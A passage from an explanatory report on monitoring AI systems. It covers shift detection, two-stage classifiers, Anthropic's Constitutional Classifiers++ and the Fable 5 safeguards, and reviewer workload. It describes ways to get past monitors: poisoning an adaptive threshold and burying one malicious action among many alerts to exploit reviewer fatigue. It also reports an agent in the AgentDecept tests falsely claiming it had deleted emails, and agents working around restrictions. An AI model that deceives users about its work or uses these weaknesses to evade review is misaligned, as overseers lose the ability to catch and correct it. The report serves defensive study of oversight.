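### Detecting shift and adapting online

Benign shift can invalidate a threshold without any visible error, so operators may want an automatic warning when scores change. Leong tested such a warning on four safety classifiers: two small DeBERTa-based models, Llama Guard 3, and ShieldGemma. All four classify text rather than the activations of the model they protect.

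The warning system compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

D = maxₓ |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. It raises an alarm when D passes a limit set on harmless traffic. In each test, Leong sent 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. The system detected the change in 694 of 800 tests, or 87%, counting only those where it stayed quiet both before the change and on a separate harmless stream. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to react.

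Depending on the classifier, 2% to 10% of the harmless 500-prompt streams triggered a false alarm. A service that handles a million prompts a day processes 2,000 such streams, so at these rates it would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a day. Most of the new prompts in the detection tests were harmful, so the 87% figure mainly measures how well the system detects a surge in harmful requests.

Leong's test on mixed harmless traffic is more relevant to benign shift. The traffic combined general prompts, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, and was scored with one of the DeBERTa classifiers. The warning system's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated the system on the mixture. Benign shift can therefore cause false alarms in the warning system as well as in the monitors it checks. Leong had removed prompts that the classifier scored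 as probably unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing, but the remaining creative prompts still contributed most to the alarms.

A general shift test raises such alarms because it compares the whole distribution of scores, while the false-positive rate depends only on the part above the threshold. Suppose the scores of the lowest-scoring half of harmless inputs drop by one standard deviation. No input crosses the threshold and the false-positive rate stays at 1%, but D is 0.34. The alarm limit in one of Leong's set-ups was 0.187, so this change would trigger an alarm. Now suppose 2% of harmless inputs move from the middle of the distribution to above the threshold. The false-positive rate triples to 3%, but D is only about 0.02, so the test would probably miss the change.

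Counting alerts is more direct. In experiments with updated models, Shire and Kim counted how many stored harmless prompts exceeded the threshold. This identified 93.6% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 88.6% of the others, compared with about half for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. When the inputs change, the operator has to count alerts on new traffic and label a sample of them.

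An operator who gets labels quickly can adjust the threshold continuously. Leong mentions a method by Gibbs and Candès that works without exchangeability, but did not test it. A simple rule of this kind updates the threshold T after each harmless input:

T ← T + η(a − α)

where a is 1 if the input raised an alert and 0 if it didn't, α is the target rate and η sets the size of the step. With a 1% target, each false positive raises the threshold 99 times as far as each correctly passed input lowers it, so the two balance when one harmless input in 100 raises an alert. Adding up the updates over n harmless inputs gives

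average false-positive rate − α = (T_end − T_start) / (ηn)

If scores lie between 0 and 1 and η is 0.01, the false positive rate over 100,000 harmless inputs will be within about 0.1 percentage points of the target, however the traffic changes.

The rule requires a quick and correct verdict on every alert. If the operator counts all alerts as false until someone reviews them, a wave of attacks raises the threshold and lets later attacks through. An attacker can get the same result by sending many harmless prompts that look suspicious. Because the rule controls only the overall average, the false alert rate can stay at 1% while a small group of users, such as Swahili speakers, gets false alerts ten times as often as everyone else.

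## Two-stage screening and what deployed systems report

Raising a threshold reduces false positives but also loses detections. Two-stage screening avoids much of that loss. A monitor that needs little compute, often a probe, runs on all the traffic, and a slower, more accurate classifier runs only on what the first monitor flags. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, whose quick first step rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

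### Why the first stage can afford false positives

In the earlier example, harmful inputs score three standard deviations above harmless ones on average. If an alert blocks the user's answer, the operator may want a false-positive rate of only 0.05%, and at that rate the probe catches 39% of harmful inputs. If an alert only triggers a second check, the operator can accept a rate of 5%, and the probe catches 91%.

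Suppose the system screens a million exchanges (each a user's request and the model's answer), 100 of which are harmful. The second classifier clears 99% of the harmless exchanges it receives and confirms 95% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 999,900 | 100 |
| Passed on by the probe | 49,995 | 91 |
| Also flagged by the second classifier | 500 | 86 |

The whole system detects 86% of harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, more than twice the share the probe detects alone at the same rate. Nine of the 14 harmful exchanges it misses never reach the second classifier, which is why operators set the first threshold low.

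The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. A probe costs almost nothing, so f determines nearly the whole bill. Here f is 5%, and the second classifier costs a twentieth of what it would cost to run on everything.

The first stage can be useful even if it is extremely imprecise. Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases in which a misconfiguration had connected a model to the open internet during a cybersecurity test. This search used text rather than activations, but the logic is the same. The first scan, for signs such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but no others as severe.

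### Errors that both stages share

The example assumed that the second classifier clears 99% of the harmless exchanges it receives. In symbols, the final false-positive rate is

P = P₁ · P₂|₁

where P₁ is the probe's false-positive rate and P₂|₁ is the second classifier's rate on harmless exchanges that the probe has already flagged. The second figure is usually higher than the classifier's rate on ordinary traffic, because the probe passes on the exchanges that look most like attacks.

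Suppose the second classifier would flag 1% of harmless exchanges, or about 10,000, if it ran on all of them. If its errors were unrelated to the probe's, the probe would also flag only 5% of those 10,000, and the final false positive rate would be 0.05%. If the probe flagged half of them, the final rate would be 0.5%. If it flagged all of them, the final rate would be 1%, and the probe would have saved computation without preventing any of the second classifier's false positives.

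Two stages that learn from the same examples are likely to share errors. In work by He and colleagues, for instance, both the probes and the fine-tuned language model had difficulty with harmless requests containing bioweapons terms. A third classifier trained on the same data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

A second stage also reduces the effect of benign shift but doesn't eliminate it. If the probe's false-positive rate on long coding prompts rises from 5% to 40%, and the second classifier still wrongly flags 1% of what it receives, the final rate on those prompts rises from 0.05% to 0.4%. That is still low, but programmers get eight times as many false alerts as before. The final rate can't exceed the second classifier's own rate on such prompts, since an alert requires both stages to flag the exchange.

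The operator may notice the higher computing cost first. If coding prompts make up a tenth of traffic, the share of exchanges passed to the second stage rises from 5% to 8.5%, which increases that stage's computing bill by 70%. A jump in this share is therefore a useful early warning, but someone still has to check whether the extra exchanges are harmless.

### Sending only the middle scores to a language model

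Kramár and colleagues used a different rule, with two thresholds, in their experiment with probes for cyberattack requests. Prompts that score below the lower threshold count as harmless and prompts above the upper one count as attacks, with no further check. Prompts in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdict replaces the probe's.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with Flash judging every prompt, then move prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range. The probe labels the lowest-scoring prompts "harmless" and the highest-scoring ones "attack". At each step, the researchers move prompts from whichever end adds the least error per Flash call saved, which gives the lowest error for each level of spending.

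The rolling-window probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Flash had one of 2.04%. Combining them, with about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, gave a lower error than either alone. As the share sent to Flash increased, the error fell to a minimum and then rose.

An invented example shows how a probe and Flash can make fewer errors together than either makes alone. Suppose the probe misjudges 26 of 1,000 prompts, and 20 of those 26 are among the 80 prompts with middling scores. Flash misjudges 20 of the 1,000, but only 8 of those 80. If Flash judges the 80 and the probe judges the other 920, they make 8 + 6 = 14 errors. Flash would make 12 errors on the 920, compared with the probe's 6.

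Kramár and colleagues also report that combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts were the same length, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The reported cost may therefore be for a combination that sends fewer prompts to Flash, or the prompts it sends may be shorter than average. Their appendix gives the share sent to Flash at the best setting as about 3%, which fits the reported cost better.

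The evidence for the saving is much stronger than for the gain in accuracy. Most of the combinations have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, largely because the result depends on which of 100 training runs the researchers happen to select. They also compared settings on the test data, which slightly favours the best one. As the second stage, Flash gave a lower error than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

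The researchers report the combination's weighted error but not its false-positive rate. In this design, the second stage can add false positives as well as remove them. A harmless prompt that scores just below a single threshold would normally pass, but with two thresholds it may go to Flash, which in the main tests wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless security questions as the probe did.

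Benign shift can cause false positives at the upper threshold. If an unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt scores above it, the system treats the prompt as an attack without sending it to Flash. An operator can avoid this by removing the upper threshold and sending every high-scoring prompt to the language model. This adds little computation as long as few prompts score that high.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

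Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers take their name from a written list of rules, the "constitution", which developers use to generate training examples. They block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues describe four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*:

| Version | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
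|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, both reading text | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

In the third version, a small language model reads everything, which takes 77% of the compute, and passes about 10% of traffic to a model three times its size. The fourth version replaces the small model with a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Sonnet writes its answer. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. These two changes explain the drop in compute. Removing the small model lowers it from 27.8 to 6.4, and passing on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% lowers it to 3.5.

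The second classifier doesn't overrule the probe in this version. For each exchange passed on, the system computes

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

and refuses if z is too high. Suppose the limit is 0 (an invented value). If the probe gives a harmless exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, z is −0.7 and the exchange passes. If benign shift pushes the probe's score up to 4 while the classifier stays at −4, z is 0.4 and the system refuses. The classifier therefore corrects moderate errors by the probe, but a large enough error still gets through.

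Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores because doing so made the system harder to attack. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe and the text classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two text classifiers did, so each could catch some attacks that the other missed. Because this comparison used attacks, it doesn't show that the two stages make different mistakes on harmless traffic. The training suggests some overlap in those mistakes, since the probe learned from much of the same data as the text classifiers.

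Harmless scientific questions seem to be a particular problem for the probe. When the researchers set the probe and the text classifiers to each flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, though they don't report by how much. A text classifier as the second stage could plausibly clear many of these requests, but the published results don't include a separate refusal rate for science.

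Cunningham and colleagues tested the final version on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on it. This version would have refused 0.05% of queries. Only the 5.5% that the probe sent to the second stage could be refused, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

The researchers compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's original system in 2025, a drop of 87%. In their own table, the drop is only about a third, from the 0.073% refused by their implementation of the older design. The third version refused less than the probe version, at 0.036%, though differences in traffic could again explain part of this. The clearest benefit of adding the probe is the eightfold cut in compute.

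Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the probe version in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older, text-only two-stage version. At the older version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, so finding only one is weak evidence of an improvement. But it is reassuring that the probe version, which uses much less compute, didn't do noticeably worse.

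### Why 0.05% is not a false-positive rate

The 0.05% figure, like the earlier 0.38%, includes all refusals, even correct ones, so it is only an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries.

The figure also describes the whole system rather than the probe alone. The probe's own false-positive rate must be close to 5.5%, because harmful requests about weapons can't plausibly make up more than a small fraction of the traffic it passes on. An operator who copied the probe and its threshold but left out the second stage would refuse about one query in 18.

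The unit also matters, because the rate per query implied by a session rate depends on session length. Anthropic later reported that safeguards on another model triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If each query has an independent 0.05% chance of a refusal, about 5% of 100-query sessions will contain at least one. With 20 queries per session, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of queries, roughly five times as high.

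### Claude Fable 5

That other model was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic also offered the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of partners as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train competing models on its answers. When one of them triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the app told the user. For developers using Anthropic's API, the request was blocked unless they had set up a fallback.

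Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The figure of under 5% of sessions includes all triggers, correct or not.

At least some of these safeguards use activations. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the cybersecurity safeguard has the same two stages as Constitutional Classifiers++. A probe reads activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a language-model classifier, and the decision combines the verdicts of both. Anthropic's later post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), describes the biology safeguards as smaller automated AI systems and doesn't mention activations, so the biology figures below may not come from activation monitors.

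Users soon complained about the filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples of the cybersecurity and biology filters triggering were spreading online and that the filters seemed quite sensitive. SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, reported that the safeguards were blocking software engineering and penetration-testing prompts that users considered routine. (Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.) One practitioner quoted there took the 5% for a false-positive rate and said that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often in testing. That is compatible with the 5%, which is an average over all users' sessions, because most users never ask about security.

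The system card also reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects without a system prompt and 0.49% with the one used in Anthropic's chat app. Anthropic ran this test with the switch to Opus 4.8 turned on, so a harmless prompt that triggered a classifier and then got a good answer from Opus would presumably not count as a refusal. These rates are therefore weak evidence about how often the classifiers are wrong.

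#### Two changes to the classifiers

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access to them and trained a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reports that the new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how much more often.

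The biology safeguards, by contrast, became less strict. When Fable 5 launched, they blocked almost all biology queries. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. On 7 August it announced that these changes had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now answer questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

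Fallbacks fell by 85%, but the false-positive rate may have fallen by a different amount. Some fallbacks are correct, and some queries stopped triggering the classifier because Anthropic changed its rules about what to block. The announcement doesn't separate the effect of the rule change from improvements in the classifier's accuracy.

#### Policy choice or distribution shift?

Anthropic had decided in advance to block many harmless requests. It calls this a safety margin: the classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. In a later post, Anthropic listed how the cybersecurity classifiers should treat four kinds of request:

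| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

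Under these rules, blocking a penetration tester is a correct result, while blocking someone who is debugging a web page is a false positive. The complaints in SecurityBrief UK include both kinds of work. A better probe or a different threshold could help the person debugging, but it can do little for the penetration tester, because a tester and a criminal can send the same words and differ in whether the system's owner has given permission. For such users, Anthropic has a verification programme that gives approved people access to models with fewer restrictions.

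The rise in false positives on coding after 30 June doesn't look like benign distribution shift either. Anthropic reported it as a downside of the new classifier, not as the result of a change in what programmers were asking. It resembles the earlier examples in which retraining changes the scores of the same inputs. The biology blocks at launch were even more clearly a policy choice, since Anthropic knew before release that the classifier would block almost every biology query.

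Later models show that a policy change can reduce cybersecurity fallbacks with little change to the safeguards. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users may look for vulnerabilities in source code. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent on Opus 5, which also uses a probe on every request followed by a second model. Anthropic made the same exception for Fable 5.1.

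Whether the wide margin was worthwhile depends on the alternative. Anthropic argues that a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to develop, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a user who falls back to Opus in 5% of cases would otherwise have had to use it all the time. That is persuasive for most users, but less so for biologists, who paid for a new model and at first got the old one for nearly every question in their field, and for developers whose software had requests blocked instead of answered.

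This doesn't rule out benign shift. Some harmless requests may well have triggered the classifiers because they were longer, more technical or otherwise different from the ones Anthropic had tested. To find out, the company would have to keep the rules, classifiers and thresholds fixed and compare the false-positive rate on its test data before launch with the rate on labelled traffic afterwards. The policy would explain the false positives if both rates were equally high, but shift would be the likelier cause if the rate were much higher after launch. Anthropic hasn't published this comparison, but it should have the data to make one, because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives.

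## Alert thresholds and the workload of human reviewers

Suppose an operator monitors 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor detects 80% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It therefore raises 80 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only one alert in 126 is correct. At five minutes each, the alerts take 840 hours to read, a full day's work for 105 people. (These numbers are invented, although *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) also assumes 12 alerts an hour in its staffing estimates.)

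### From three rates to precision

With b, D and P again standing for the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate, precision is the share of the flag rate that comes from correct alerts:

precision = b·D / (b·D + (1 − b)·P)

In the example, b is 0.00001, so precision is 0.000008 / (0.000008 + 0.001), or about 0.8%.

Dividing correct alerts by false ones shows what each rate contributes:

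correct alerts / false alerts = b/(1 − b) · D/P

The monitor flags 80% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones, so a harmful conversation is 800 times as likely to be flagged. But the odds that a conversation is harmful are only about 1 to 100,000 before an alert, and an alert raises them to 1 to 125, a precision of about 0.8%. Perfect detection would raise precision only to 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 7.4%.

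The argument comes from computer security, where Axelsson made it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and developed it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is.

Axelsson's main example is a small computer network that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 0.002%. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, two-thirds of the alarms are real if the detector catches everything, and 58% are real if it catches 70%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, at most 2% are real. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate.

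### Starting from the size of the team

An operator can also calculate the highest acceptable false-positive rate from the number of alerts the team can read. If the team can read 1,000 alerts a day and 80 of them are correct, at most 920 can be false. The false-positive rate can then be no higher than 920 in 9,999,900 harmless cases, or about 0.009%, and confirming a rate that low takes over 30,000 labelled harmless cases. At that rate, only 8% of alerts are correct. For half of them to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.0008%.

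This assumes that the monitor still detects 80% of harmful conversations at the lower false-positive rate, which would take a better monitor. Raising the existing monitor's threshold makes it miss more of them. If harmful and harmless scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, a monitor that catches 80% at a 0.1% false-positive rate catches about 58% at 0.009%. The team would then read 1,000 alerts a day and find 58 harmful conversations, instead of reading 10,080 and finding 80.

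The 9,080 alerts that the stricter threshold removes contain only 22 harmful conversations, so reviewers would have to read for about 34 hours to find each one. Overall precision is 0.8%, but it is 5.8% among the 1,000 highest-scoring alerts and 0.24% among the rest.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents produces a far smaller queue. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, is a language model that reads the text of each session, including the agent's written reasoning. It reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months and sent people roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, according to Shapiro's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an article on the news site AiNews. That is about seven alerts a day, or at most 0.005% of sessions if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million.

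Many of those alerts came from OpenAI's own staff testing the system, so they don't give a false-positive rate. The small number also depends on OpenAI's threshold for moderate severity. OpenAI classes some misbehaviour, such as working around restrictions, as common, which it defines as less than 1% of traffic. For 20 million sessions, 1% would be 200,000. The monitor flagged everything that employees had themselves reported, but OpenAI can't yet say how much it misses. Reading every session with such a large model is also much more expensive than using it as a second stage.

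### Adding a benign shift

Now suppose a tenth of the 10 million conversations contain very long prompts, and the monitor flags 1.2% of the harmless ones among them, as the rolling-window probe did with long harmless prompts in the Gemini tests. The false positive rate for the other nine-tenths is still 0.1%.

| Traffic | Harmless conversations | False-positive rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
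| Long prompts | 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| Everything else | 9 million | 0.1% | 9,000 |
| Total | 10 million | 0.21% | 21,000 |

Long prompts make up a tenth of the traffic but produce 57% of the false alerts. If the monitor still catches 80 harmful conversations, precision falls to 0.4% and reviewers' reading time rises to about 1,760 hours a day.

Five minutes is also an optimistic estimate for reviewing a prompt the size of a code repository. At 20 minutes each, the long prompts would take 4,000 hours, and everything else about 760. The workload therefore depends on which inputs the shift affects as well as how many alerts it adds.

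If the team raises the threshold until it again has 1,000 alerts a day, it misses more harmful conversations than before. In the same normal model, with long prompts scoring higher on average and harmful scores unchanged, the team finds 46 harmful conversations instead of 58. Long prompts then produce 73% of the false alerts, up from 57%, because a stricter threshold removes a smaller share of the alerts from inputs whose scores have shifted upwards. Long prompts still produce fewer false alerts than they did at the old threshold.

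### What a stricter threshold costs in practice

With real scores, the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections can be worse than the normal model predicts. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes for deception by AI agents that handle everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox. An agent counts as deceptive if its report to the user is misleading given what it had done and seen. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

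The researchers replayed the agents' transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. One probe was trained to detect outright false claims. A second detector combined that probe with one for concealment and one for evasive wording, and raised an alert if any of the three did. The tests below used transcripts from Gemini agents.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
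|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three kinds of deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 2% to 1% halves the false alerts but loses two-thirds of the detections of false claims. An operator who chose the probe for its AUROC of 0.979 and then set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate to limit reviewers' workload would miss four out of five false claims.

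Of the 37 test runs with false claims, the probe caught 7 at the stricter threshold and 21 at the looser one. The 95% intervals are wide, roughly 9% to 34% and 41% to 71%, but they don't overlap. Loosening the threshold from 1% to 2% added as many false alerts as the first 1% had produced and twice as many detections, so the highest scores were not the most reliable. With so few cases this could be chance, but it suggests that some harmless turns score higher than most deceptive ones.

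Zhang and colleagues set the false-positive rate per neutral turn but measured the detection rate per run, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alerts on different turns were independent, a monitor with a 2% false-positive rate per turn would flag 28% of honest runs.

The real share of honest runs that raise an alert is probably much lower, judging by the AUROC and assuming it compares whole runs. At the 2% threshold, 43% of deceptive runs score too low to raise an alert. If 28% of honest runs scored above that threshold, each of them would outrank all of those deceptive runs, and the AUROC could be no higher than 1 − 0.43 × 0.28, or 0.88. For it to reach 0.979, at most about 5% of honest runs can have scored above the threshold. The false alerts must therefore cluster in a few runs, which leaves fewer runs to read for a team that reviews whole runs but is worse for the users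 whose tasks keep setting off the monitor.

### Thresholds based on costs

The size of the team is a practical limit, but it doesn't determine how large the team should be. For that, the operator has to put a price on each kind of error. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, works through an invented business in which a language model drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses one to the wrong person. A mistake that reaches a customer costs $50. A false alarm costs $0.42, which pays for about 30 seconds of a senior employee's time. The expected cost per query is

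b·(1 − D)·c_miss + (1 − b)·P·c_false

where c_miss and c_false are the two prices and b is the share of drafts with the mistake, which Munigety assumes is 2%. Without a monitor, 1,000 queries contain 20 mistakes and cost $1,000. The monitor tracks features in the activations of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, that respond to particular names. At the best threshold, it catches over 99% of the mistakes with almost no false alarms, and the expected cost falls to $8.96.

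This test includes benign shift. At a lower threshold, the false-positive rate was 1% on familiar sentences, 3% on sentences with unfamiliar content and 4% on sentences with a new structure, while the AUROC stayed at 1.00. Munigety assumed that 30% of real traffic would be of the two unfamiliar kinds. Raising the threshold removed nearly all of these false alarms and hardly any detections, because the monitor separates the two classes almost perfectly. The sentences come from simple templates, so few operators can expect the same result.

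#### How the answer depends on the base rate

Lowering a threshold raises both D and P. It saves money if

(increase in D) / (increase in P) > (1 − b)·c_false / (b·c_miss)

At Munigety's prices and a 2% error rate, the right-hand side is 0.41, so an extra percentage point of false positives is worth accepting if it raises detection by at least 0.41 points. At a 20% error rate, the extra point only has to raise detection by 0.03 points, so the operator should accept many more false alarms. At the running example's base rate of 0.001%, it would have to raise detection by 840 points, which is impossible. The operator should then lower the threshold only in very small steps, and only while each step adds at least 840 times as much detection as false positives.

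Munigety found the same dependence when comparing ways to combine the activation monitor with a hand-written grammar rule. The monitor alone was cheapest at error rates from 0.5% to 10%. At 20%, it was cheaper to raise an alert whenever either the monitor or the rule did.

Kramár and colleagues weight errors for Gemini so that an extra percentage point of false positives is justified only if it adds at least ten points of detection. These weights would suit, for example, a base rate of 0.1% and a miss that is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

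At $50 an hour for reviewers, reading all 10,080 alerts costs $42,000 a day, or $525 for each harmful conversation found. Finding the 22 that the stricter threshold would miss costs about $1,720 each. Someone trying to stop help with biological weapons would readily pay that, but it is hard to justify for catching insults.

#### What the formula leaves out

Munigety's formula leaves out the cost of having people review correct alerts. At $0.42 per alert, including this cost adds about $8 per 1,000 queries and nearly doubles the reported cost. It barely affects the choice of threshold, since any good threshold catches nearly all the mistakes.

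More seriously, the formula assumes that reviewers catch every flagged mistake. If reviewers approved one flagged mistake in ten, about two more mistakes per 1,000 queries would reach customers, at a cost of $99. That is eleven times the $8.96 that Munigety calculates for the whole system. The reliability of reviewers can therefore matter more than small differences between monitors.

### How well people review alerts

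Axelsson expected operators to stop trusting a detector, and perhaps ignore it completely, if half its alarms were false. He extrapolated this from research on power stations, paper mills and large ships, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. In the running example, over 99% of the alerts are false.

*Cry Wolf* (2020) provides a set of real network alarms and software for testing how people classify them. It notes that often more than 95% of the alarms from such systems are false, and cites earlier research in which people performed worse when real events were rare and false alarms common. In a first trial, 51 people each classified 50 alarms, of which either 50% or 86% were false. They took a median of 15.6 minutes, or about 19 seconds per alarm. Network alarms are much shorter than chatbot conversations, but the trial shows that people can move through a queue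 quickly when nothing makes them slow down.

#### A simulation of fatigue

If people become less careful as they read more alerts, sending them more can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this with a simulated reviewer and 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A language model scored the risk of most actions, simple rules scored the clear cases, and any action that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer.

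The simulated reviewer makes no errors on the first C alerts. After that, each further alert lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of alerts so far. With C = 25, the reviewer reaches the lowest level after 65 alerts.

| Alerts before fatigue starts (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
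|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, more dangerous actions get through when the reviewer checks every action than when the reviewer checks about two-thirds of them, because each harmless action uses up attention that a later dangerous one needs. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and no people took part. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break, and one person judged which actions counted as dangerous. When three language models with different instructions labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately.

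An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones that also raise alerts. In the simulation, a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sends 26% catches it every time until there are about 100 harmless actions. Axelsson mentions an older form of the trick, in which burglars test an alarm during a building's working hours, when security staff are used to false alarms. Benign shift can also fill the reviewer's queue with false alarms, even if nobody intends it.

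#### A study of people

The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask the user to approve each command before it runs. The study's 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. In each session, researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

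The testers also did worse as sessions went on. About 17% rejected the command early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, but the people who got through 50 requests may also have been faster or less careful from the start. Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, so even early in a session the testers did worse than the simulated reviewer ever does.

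Anthropic had an incentive to publish this result because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes would harm nobody, and the requests interrupted another task. A reviewer whose only job is to find harmful conversations would probably do better.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% reported in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That post also describes a second check that reduces false positives but increases misses. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones.

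The operator needs to know what share of harmful conversations the monitor flags and reviewers then recognise. If the monitor detects 80% of harmful conversations and reviewers recognise 90% of those, the system catches 72%. If reviewers recognise only half, it catches 40%. A stricter threshold that detects 58% would also catch 40% if the shorter queue allowed reviewers to recognise 69% of the harmful conversations they see. The published studies don't measure whether a shorter queue improves recognition this much for people who review alerts from activation monitors.

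### Which alerts to read first

When a team can't read every alert, the order in which it reads them determines what it finds. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first has the same effect as raising the threshold to match the team's capacity. In the running example before the shift, the 1,000 highest-scoring alerts contain 58 harmful conversations, compared with 8 in 1,000 random alerts.

A random sample, however, lets the operator estimate how many alerts are false. If the team combines the two methods by reading the top 800 alerts and a random 200 of the rest, it still finds about 56 harmful conversations a day and can also notice when the false-positive rate starts to rise.

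#### When the scores don't help

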